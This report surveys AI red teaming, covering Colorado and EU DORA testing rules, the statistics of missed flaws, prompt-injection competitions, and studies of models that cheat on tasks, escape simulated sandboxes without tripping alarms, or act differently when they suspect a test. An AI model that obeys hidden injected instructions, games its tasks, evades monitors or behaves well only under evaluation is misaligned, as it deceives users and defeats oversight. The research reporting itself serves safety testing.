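The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed an act on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, that included a defense for companies. To use it, a company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of user feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or red teaming as NIST uses the term. The company also had to comply otherwise with NIST's general risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with a framework at least as strict as the act.

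The company had to prove all this, and it could use the defense only against the attorney general. A rejected job applicant could still sue under other laws. But Colorado, like Texas, let the company's own employees do the red teaming.

Soon afterwards, an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, overstated the legal effect of red teaming when it said that companies could comply with Colorado's act by showing they had done it. Testing would not have helped them unless they also fixed the problems it found. The article also predicted that regulators would probably soon require independent testers, but Colorado moved in the other direction.

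In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that on April 27 a judge approved an agreement suspending enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a motion that xAI had yet to file. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules* (Luitel, 2026) reports that the replacement passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that the suspension covers it too. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, but the attorney general cannot yet punish those that do not.

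The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly gives people rights when software materially influences a decision about them. They can learn that a company used it, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The red-team defense is gone. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends keeping any testing program built to earn the defense, although the statute "no longer rewards it." (Most of the new act, apparently including the repeal of the old one, takes effect only in January, so the defense may technically survive until then. With enforcement suspended, no company is likely to need it.)

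Red teaming may still affect a developer's position under the new act, though mostly to its disadvantage. Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about known limitations and risks, so they may have to disclose what a red team finds. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally allow 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured, but can skip this step if the violation was knowing. If a developer hid the age bias from its customers, its own red team's report might be used to prove that it knew.

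The disclosure duty is a good rule, because employers should know about such a fault. But a developer that never tests has less to disclose, which is a reason not to test. The 2024 defense would have countered this by rewarding companies that looked for violations and fixed them. Since Colorado never enforced the act, nobody knows whether the defense would have led to more testing.

### Supervised attacks on European banks

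The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial institutions to undergo "threat-led penetration testing," in which skilled testers copy the methods of likely attackers and try to break into the institution's live systems. DORA and its technical standards regulate who does the testing and how, while the AI Act's duty of adversarial testing specifies neither.

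The standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) cover banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, the largest payment companies and insurers, the main trading venues, and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. Authorities can excuse an institution whose risks do not justify a test, and they can add other kinds of firm. The law firm Jones Day (2025) lists certain crypto-asset providers among those covered. Each institution must undergo a test at least every three years, unless the authority asks for more or less frequent testing.

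A bank's test runs roughly as follows:

1. **Choosing the target.** The bank identifies its critical or important functions, such as processing payments, and proposes which ones to test. The authority must approve the scope. Only a small control team and a few others know about the test, because the bank's security staff would be more alert if they expected an attack.
2. **Studying the attackers.** An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and how.
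3. **Attacking.** The red team should have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed objectives, called "flags," such as access to a particular payment system. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it information or access, with the authority's agreement.
4. **Replaying the attack.** The red team and the security staff exchange reports and go through the attack together. They can also try out scenarios that the red team did not have time to finish.

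The bank hires and pays the testers, but the authority is involved in their selection. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two or more years each. It must supply five references, carry insurance against its own negligence and misconduct, and either hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct. Most institutions may use their own staff if the authority approves, but every third test must be external. Banks classed as "significant," which the European Central Bank supervises, must always use external testers. In exceptional circumstances, an institution can hire external testers who do not meet all the criteria if it takes and records steps to reduce the extra risk.

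The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to each test, and takes part in every phase. The standards encourage it to choose people who are not currently supervising the bank, partly so the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn. After the test, the test managers work closely with the bank's supervisors on the findings and the repairs.

At the end, the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for fixing them, and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the result without ordering another test. The attestation confirms only that the bank carried out the test properly, so a bank could receive one even if the red team had reached every flag. DORA's general testing rules still require the bank to fix every problem the test reveals and check that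 the fixes are complete. DORA's article on these tests does not require the bank to publish anything.

### Rewarding discovery or ordering a test

The best argument for the Texas approach is that its legal reward gives companies a reason to look for problems. Without one, a cautious lawyer may advise a company not to look, because a plaintiff or an attorney general could use the written findings as evidence against it. California offers a weaker reward by letting courts give some weight to certain audits. The Texas reward also costs the state very little and can reach thousands of small companies that no regulator could supervise closely.

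Texas rewards a company for how it discovered a violation, regardless of the quality of the test or what the company did next. An hour of testing by two employees could qualify. Under DORA, a bank cannot avoid a bad result by declining to test, and the authority knows the scope of the test, the testers' qualifications and the planned repairs. DORA's drawback is the labor it requires, since two test managers may have to follow one bank for four months or more.

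Supervised tests therefore make sense for the handful of developers that train frontier models. For other companies, a defense like Colorado's would be better than the one in Texas, because Colorado's protected only companies that had repaired the fault. A minimum standard for the test would improve such a defense further.

### What could carry over to foundation models

Most of DORA's rules about people and procedure would work for AI with few changes. If a regulator's test manager had followed the outside testing of GPT-6 Astra, the regulator would have known before the launch that SecureBio was getting only four days, and could have objected. The insurance and experience requirements would also transfer, although requiring five references could exclude good newcomers in such a small field. A rule for AI could also require the largest developers to always use outside testers, as significant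 banks must.

Secret tests would also be useful. A red team could use ordinary customer accounts to ask the chatbot for instructions for making a nerve agent, without telling the staff who watch for misuse. This would test whether the company can notice and stop an attacker, as well as how the chatbot answers.

DORA also lets several banks that depend on the same technology provider share a "pooled" test of its services. Hundreds of companies may build products on one foundation model, and a similar shared test would spare each of them from commissioning its own. Some AI developers may come under DORA's existing tests, because a bank that runs a critical function on a supplier's system may have to include the supplier in the test.

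Attestations could help with the industry's complaint about conflicting state rules. Illinois could accept a test that California supervised if both states agreed on what a proper test involves.

The choice of target is the hardest part of bank red teaming to copy for foundation models. A bank can list the functions it must keep running, and its supervisor knows enough about banking to notice if an important one is missing. The red team can also agree on clear flags, because it either gets into the payment system or doesn't. A foundation model has no comparable list, because the same model may write software, tutor a child and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer doesn't know everything customers will do with it.

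Regulators could start from a list of severe risks instead. "Usable instructions for a nerve agent" would be a workable flag, though chemists would have to judge whether the instructions were usable. A flag for a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions over several weeks is much harder to set. Regulators would still need open-ended red teaming for harms not on the list.

DORA's three-year timetable would not work either, because companies replace their models every few months. A better precedent is DORA's requirement that clearing houses and securities depositories assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy applications. For a foundation model, the equivalent would be a test before each major release, and the attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to require one before risky internal use as well.

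## What a red-team result can prove

A red team that gets into a bank's payment system proves that an attacker could do the same. If it fails, the bank may be secure, or the team may have been unlucky or short of ideas. Tests of foundation models have the same asymmetry. If testers get a chatbot to give usable instructions for a nerve agent, and can reproduce the result, they have disproved the claim that it never does so. Two weeks of testing without such a result is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

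### The chance of missing a flaw

Suppose a flaw shows up in a fraction p of attempts. Any single attempt misses it with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the flaw at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw appears once in 10,000 attempts, a red team that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 9.5 percent chance of finding it. The team would need about 30,000 attempts to raise that chance to 95 percent. A chatbot that handled a million similar requests a day would show the flaw about 100 times a day.

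A team that has found no failures can use the same formula to estimate how common a flaw could still be. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. (The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3.) After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

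A failure rate of 0.1 percent still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need three million attempts without a failure. Six chemists working for two weeks would each have to make almost 36,000 attempts a day.

Software can quickly generate three million attacks, but they are not independent attempts if they are all variations on one idea. At DEF CON, all 580 attempts to make models ignore their previous instructions failed, so by the rule of three, that trick's success rate is below about 0.5 percent. Those failures provide no information about questions with a false premise, which worked much better.

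### Why the arithmetic is too optimistic

The formula treats each attack as an independent random draw, but real attackers learn from refusals and repeat what works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) shows how much this matters. It describes a month-long competition that the testing company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI and others in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 simulated settings. About 62,000 attempts, or roughly 3 percent, succeeded.

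The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack from this collection made a model break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the settings, depending on the model. With ten attacks, most models failed in nearly all settings. The 3 percent rate comes from people who were still searching for an attack, so it understates the chance of success for someone who already has a list of working ones.

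The model can change too. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview when it came out in April 2026, and a month later it tested a newer version under the same name. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version did better. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 later completed the same simulated network attack in one of ten. It also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. By May, the April result understated what the model could do.

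Testers may also get a version that customers never use. For the model behind Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That difference made the test stricter, but a difference could just as easily make a test more lenient.

Finally, n includes only attempts at harms that somebody thought of. A thousand chemistry conversations without a failure don't show whether the model will write a diet plan for a 13-year-old. Testers must also be able to recognize a failure, and at the Howard University rehearsal they sometimes could not.

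### 272,000 attacks on AI agents

An agent that reads emails, web pages or code for its user can come across instructions that a stranger has hidden there. This is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition to measure how often agents obey such instructions. UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes.

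The organizers built 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. To win, the attacker had to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's reply concealed this from the user. Participants saw the 13 models under random names, so they could not pick targets by reputation.

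After removing duplicates, the organizers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 percent) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts). But attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results. The scenario count is closer to what a determined attacker would care about, because one success in a scenario is enough.

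A few people had a large effect on the results. The researchers identified five families of attack that worked on several models with only small changes. In four of the five, all the attacks came from a single participant, a different one each time. The most successful family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without the participant behind it, some models might have looked considerably safer, and a company that hires six testers may not find one that skilled.

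When the competition's organizers reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work reliably. An attack that works in half of its reruns still reveals a flaw, but a report should give the number of reruns, because a developer that tries the attack once and sees a refusal may wrongly conclude that it has fixed the problem.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly. They also describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and real attackers usually can't. That upper bound is doubtful for a skilled attacker, because the average includes the failed attempts of hundreds of less skilled people.

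Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies helped design the scenarios. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government testers received all the attacks. The public can read only 95 of them, all against an open model from Alibaba. Keeping the rest private is reasonable while they still work, but it means most outsiders cannot check the rankings.

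### Gray Swan's tracker and the trouble with rates

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan draws on automated attacks and more than 23,000 red teamers who use its online platform. It also does private testing for AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full control of the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

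Results vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, best resisted hidden instructions, with attackers compromising it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks. A model from Nvidia did worst on that test, at 94.3 percent, so the company's work with Gray Swan does not seem to have led to lenient treatment.

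The limit of 15 attacks matters because, if each attack were independent, 150 attacks would compromise Gemini 4 Argon about 21 percent of the time. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Low cheating rates need the same caution. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so a small rate "still adds up to frequent dishonest actions."

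A cheating rate also depends on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of cases. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the figure was 11 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which it was about 30 percent. These figures could all be right, because the tests tempt models to cheat in different ways. A regulator that set a limit of 10 percent would therefore need to name the test, since the same model would pass on the first and fail on the other two.

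Testers can change a success rate by choosing which runs to count. UK AISI recently tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated test environment, without setting off an alarm. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 16 percent. The 45 percent rate is the right one for estimating what the model could do if someone got past its refusals, while the 16 percent rate describes how it behaved in the test.

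### Models that suspect a test

The sandbox results come from research that UK AISI published on December 2, 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this research as evidence that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in another AISI test, run before the model's release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

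A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior, but in one small experiment a model did change. peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs and added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The rate fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one very artificial task, so the result is more a reason for caution than a reliable estimate of the effect.

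A clean red-team result overstates a model's safety if the model behaves better when it detects a test, but a test can also understate it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents responded to safety warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

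The agents' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Agents that correctly guessed it was about heeding warnings heeded them 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because some took the warning for a trick. Telling agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured changed the results substantially. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

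If a model believes it is being tested, the effect on a red team's evidence depends on the kind of failure. Usable nerve-agent instructions are dangerous whatever the chatbot believed, so that finding remains valid. A finding that an AI agent ignored a warning is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the agent might have obeyed the same warning in a customer's office. For both kinds of failure, a test that finds no problem is also weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it believed it was being tested.

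More realistic tests would help, and UK AISI has had some success with them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and four models could not reliably tell the set-ups from real use. But in a study that included the newer Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model could tell its scenarios from real use when researchers prompted it to. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that each generation of models gets better at this, so a test that fooled one generation may not fool the next.

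Researchers may also undercount how often models recognize tests, because they rely heavily on what models write in their reasoning, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

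### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that offering red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater, which is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They base this on six published exercises and a survey of 104 research papers.

The six exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON. All found harmful or risky behavior, and none led to a decision not to release a model. Only three produced public examples of the testers' findings. Developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the developers had dealt with a risk.

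Feffer and colleagues also found that the choice of testers influenced which flaws were found. Members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and went for harms that were quick to produce, which could leave harder ones untested. Experts had more time, in two cases six or seven months, but the people who selected them may have had blind spots. Because of its conflicting interests, a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders might, but they usually have no power to block one.

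The survey showed how loosely researchers use the term "red teaming". Some hired crowdworkers to attack a model by hand, some had one model attack another, and some tampered with the training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. The rest covered both or neither. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong because it draws attention away from failures that no context could excuse.

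The charge that red teaming is only for show fits some corporate publicity very well, and the paper aims it mainly there, but it goes too far as a verdict on the practice itself. A developer that fixes a flaw and then releases the model has used red teaming properly, so the exercises may have been worthwhile even if they didn't block a release. The survey counted academic papers, and companies may test for different things in private. The paper also concedes that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which an exercise done only for show would not do.

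The objection about undisclosed fixes is much harder to answer. If a company says it found and fixed problems but publishes neither the problems nor the fixes, readers cannot tell whether the red-teaming was thorough or done for show.

The paper's remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. They include which version of the model the team will attack, how much risk is acceptable, how much time and computing power the testers have, who will see the report, who must make the repairs, and how anyone will check that they worked. The answers make a finding of no problems more informative. "Six chemists found nothing in 2,000 attempts over four days, all in English, on the version with safeguards" is a modest claim that a reader can weigh and an auditor could check against the company's records, whereas "Extensive red teaming found no serious issues" is too vague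 to be of much use.

### Testing the organization as well as the model

Majumdar and colleagues object that even a well-documented attack on a finished model comes too late. They propose keeping such attacks and adding a second level of red teaming that examines the people and decisions behind the whole system, in seven stages from the first idea to the system's retirement.

At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it would look for ways users might come to rely too much on the system, and check that the planned monitoring could work. Policy specialists, ethicists and managers would take part alongside engineers. The guiding question is what the organization "did … or not do" that could lead to failure in real conditions.

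The chatbot company that promised to test only in English shows why reviewing the plan could be useful. An ordinary red team might find the Portuguese attack after months of training, if a member happened to speak Portuguese. A team that reviewed the plan could ask on the first day why the company was testing a product for a world market in only one language. The answer might expose a planning gap that would otherwise affect the company's next five models too.

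Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not offer a trial that compares it with ordinary red teaming. Its findings would also be harder to prove. A transcript is enough to show that a safeguard failed, but managers can dispute a judgment such as "management underestimated foreign-language users." And outsiders could do this work only with access to plans and staff, which companies rarely give them.

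The paper's advice about follow-up is easier to adopt. Companies should record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new one. They do not have to remove every risk the team finds, but without this process red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise." Majumdar and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to red teaming, which makes their agreement with Feffer and colleagues on this point somewhat more persuasive.

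### Replies from practitioners

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from that work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They acknowledge the "healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and answer part of it by claiming less for red teaming than its promoters do. One lesson is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete," so a red-team report cannot certify that a system is safe.

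Unlike benchmarking, red teaming can explore harms that nobody has defined yet and help build tests for them. When models became more persuasive, for example, one red team connected a model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish, which no existing set of questions would have covered. Some of red teaming's value comes from exploring harms before structured tests for them exist, which is a good answer to the complaint that it is unstructured.

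Microsoft's team also agrees with Majumdar and colleagues that testing the model alone is not enough, though it focuses more on the software around the model than on the organization. The same model is riskier when it summarizes patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. Attackers often combine several simple weaknesses, including ordinary software flaws, so a team that attacks only the model can miss the easiest way in. Such a team can also report problems that the rest of the product would have stopped. The form of the input matters too. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when they arrived in an image, so a team that tested only text would have rated it well.

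These lessons are Microsoft's account of its own staff's work, and they do not remove the conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues identified. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for addressing them. That division is sensible engineering, but it lets the people who want to ship the product decide what to fix.

Some organizers of public red teaming, including Rumman Chowdhury, would instead stop asking red teams how common a failure is. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teaming to find failures and field testing, which observes people using a system in ordinary life, to learn how often those failures occur. OpenAI made a similar point in December 2026 about the AI agents it uses to look for flaws in its models. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes the company as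 saying that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

This division of labor makes sense, but outsiders can do only half of it. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because OpenAI has records of what its customers' agents did. An outside team that finds four ways around a chatbot's chemistry safeguards cannot look up how many customers have already found them. The developer can check its logs for this, and a useful response to a red-team report would include what it found.
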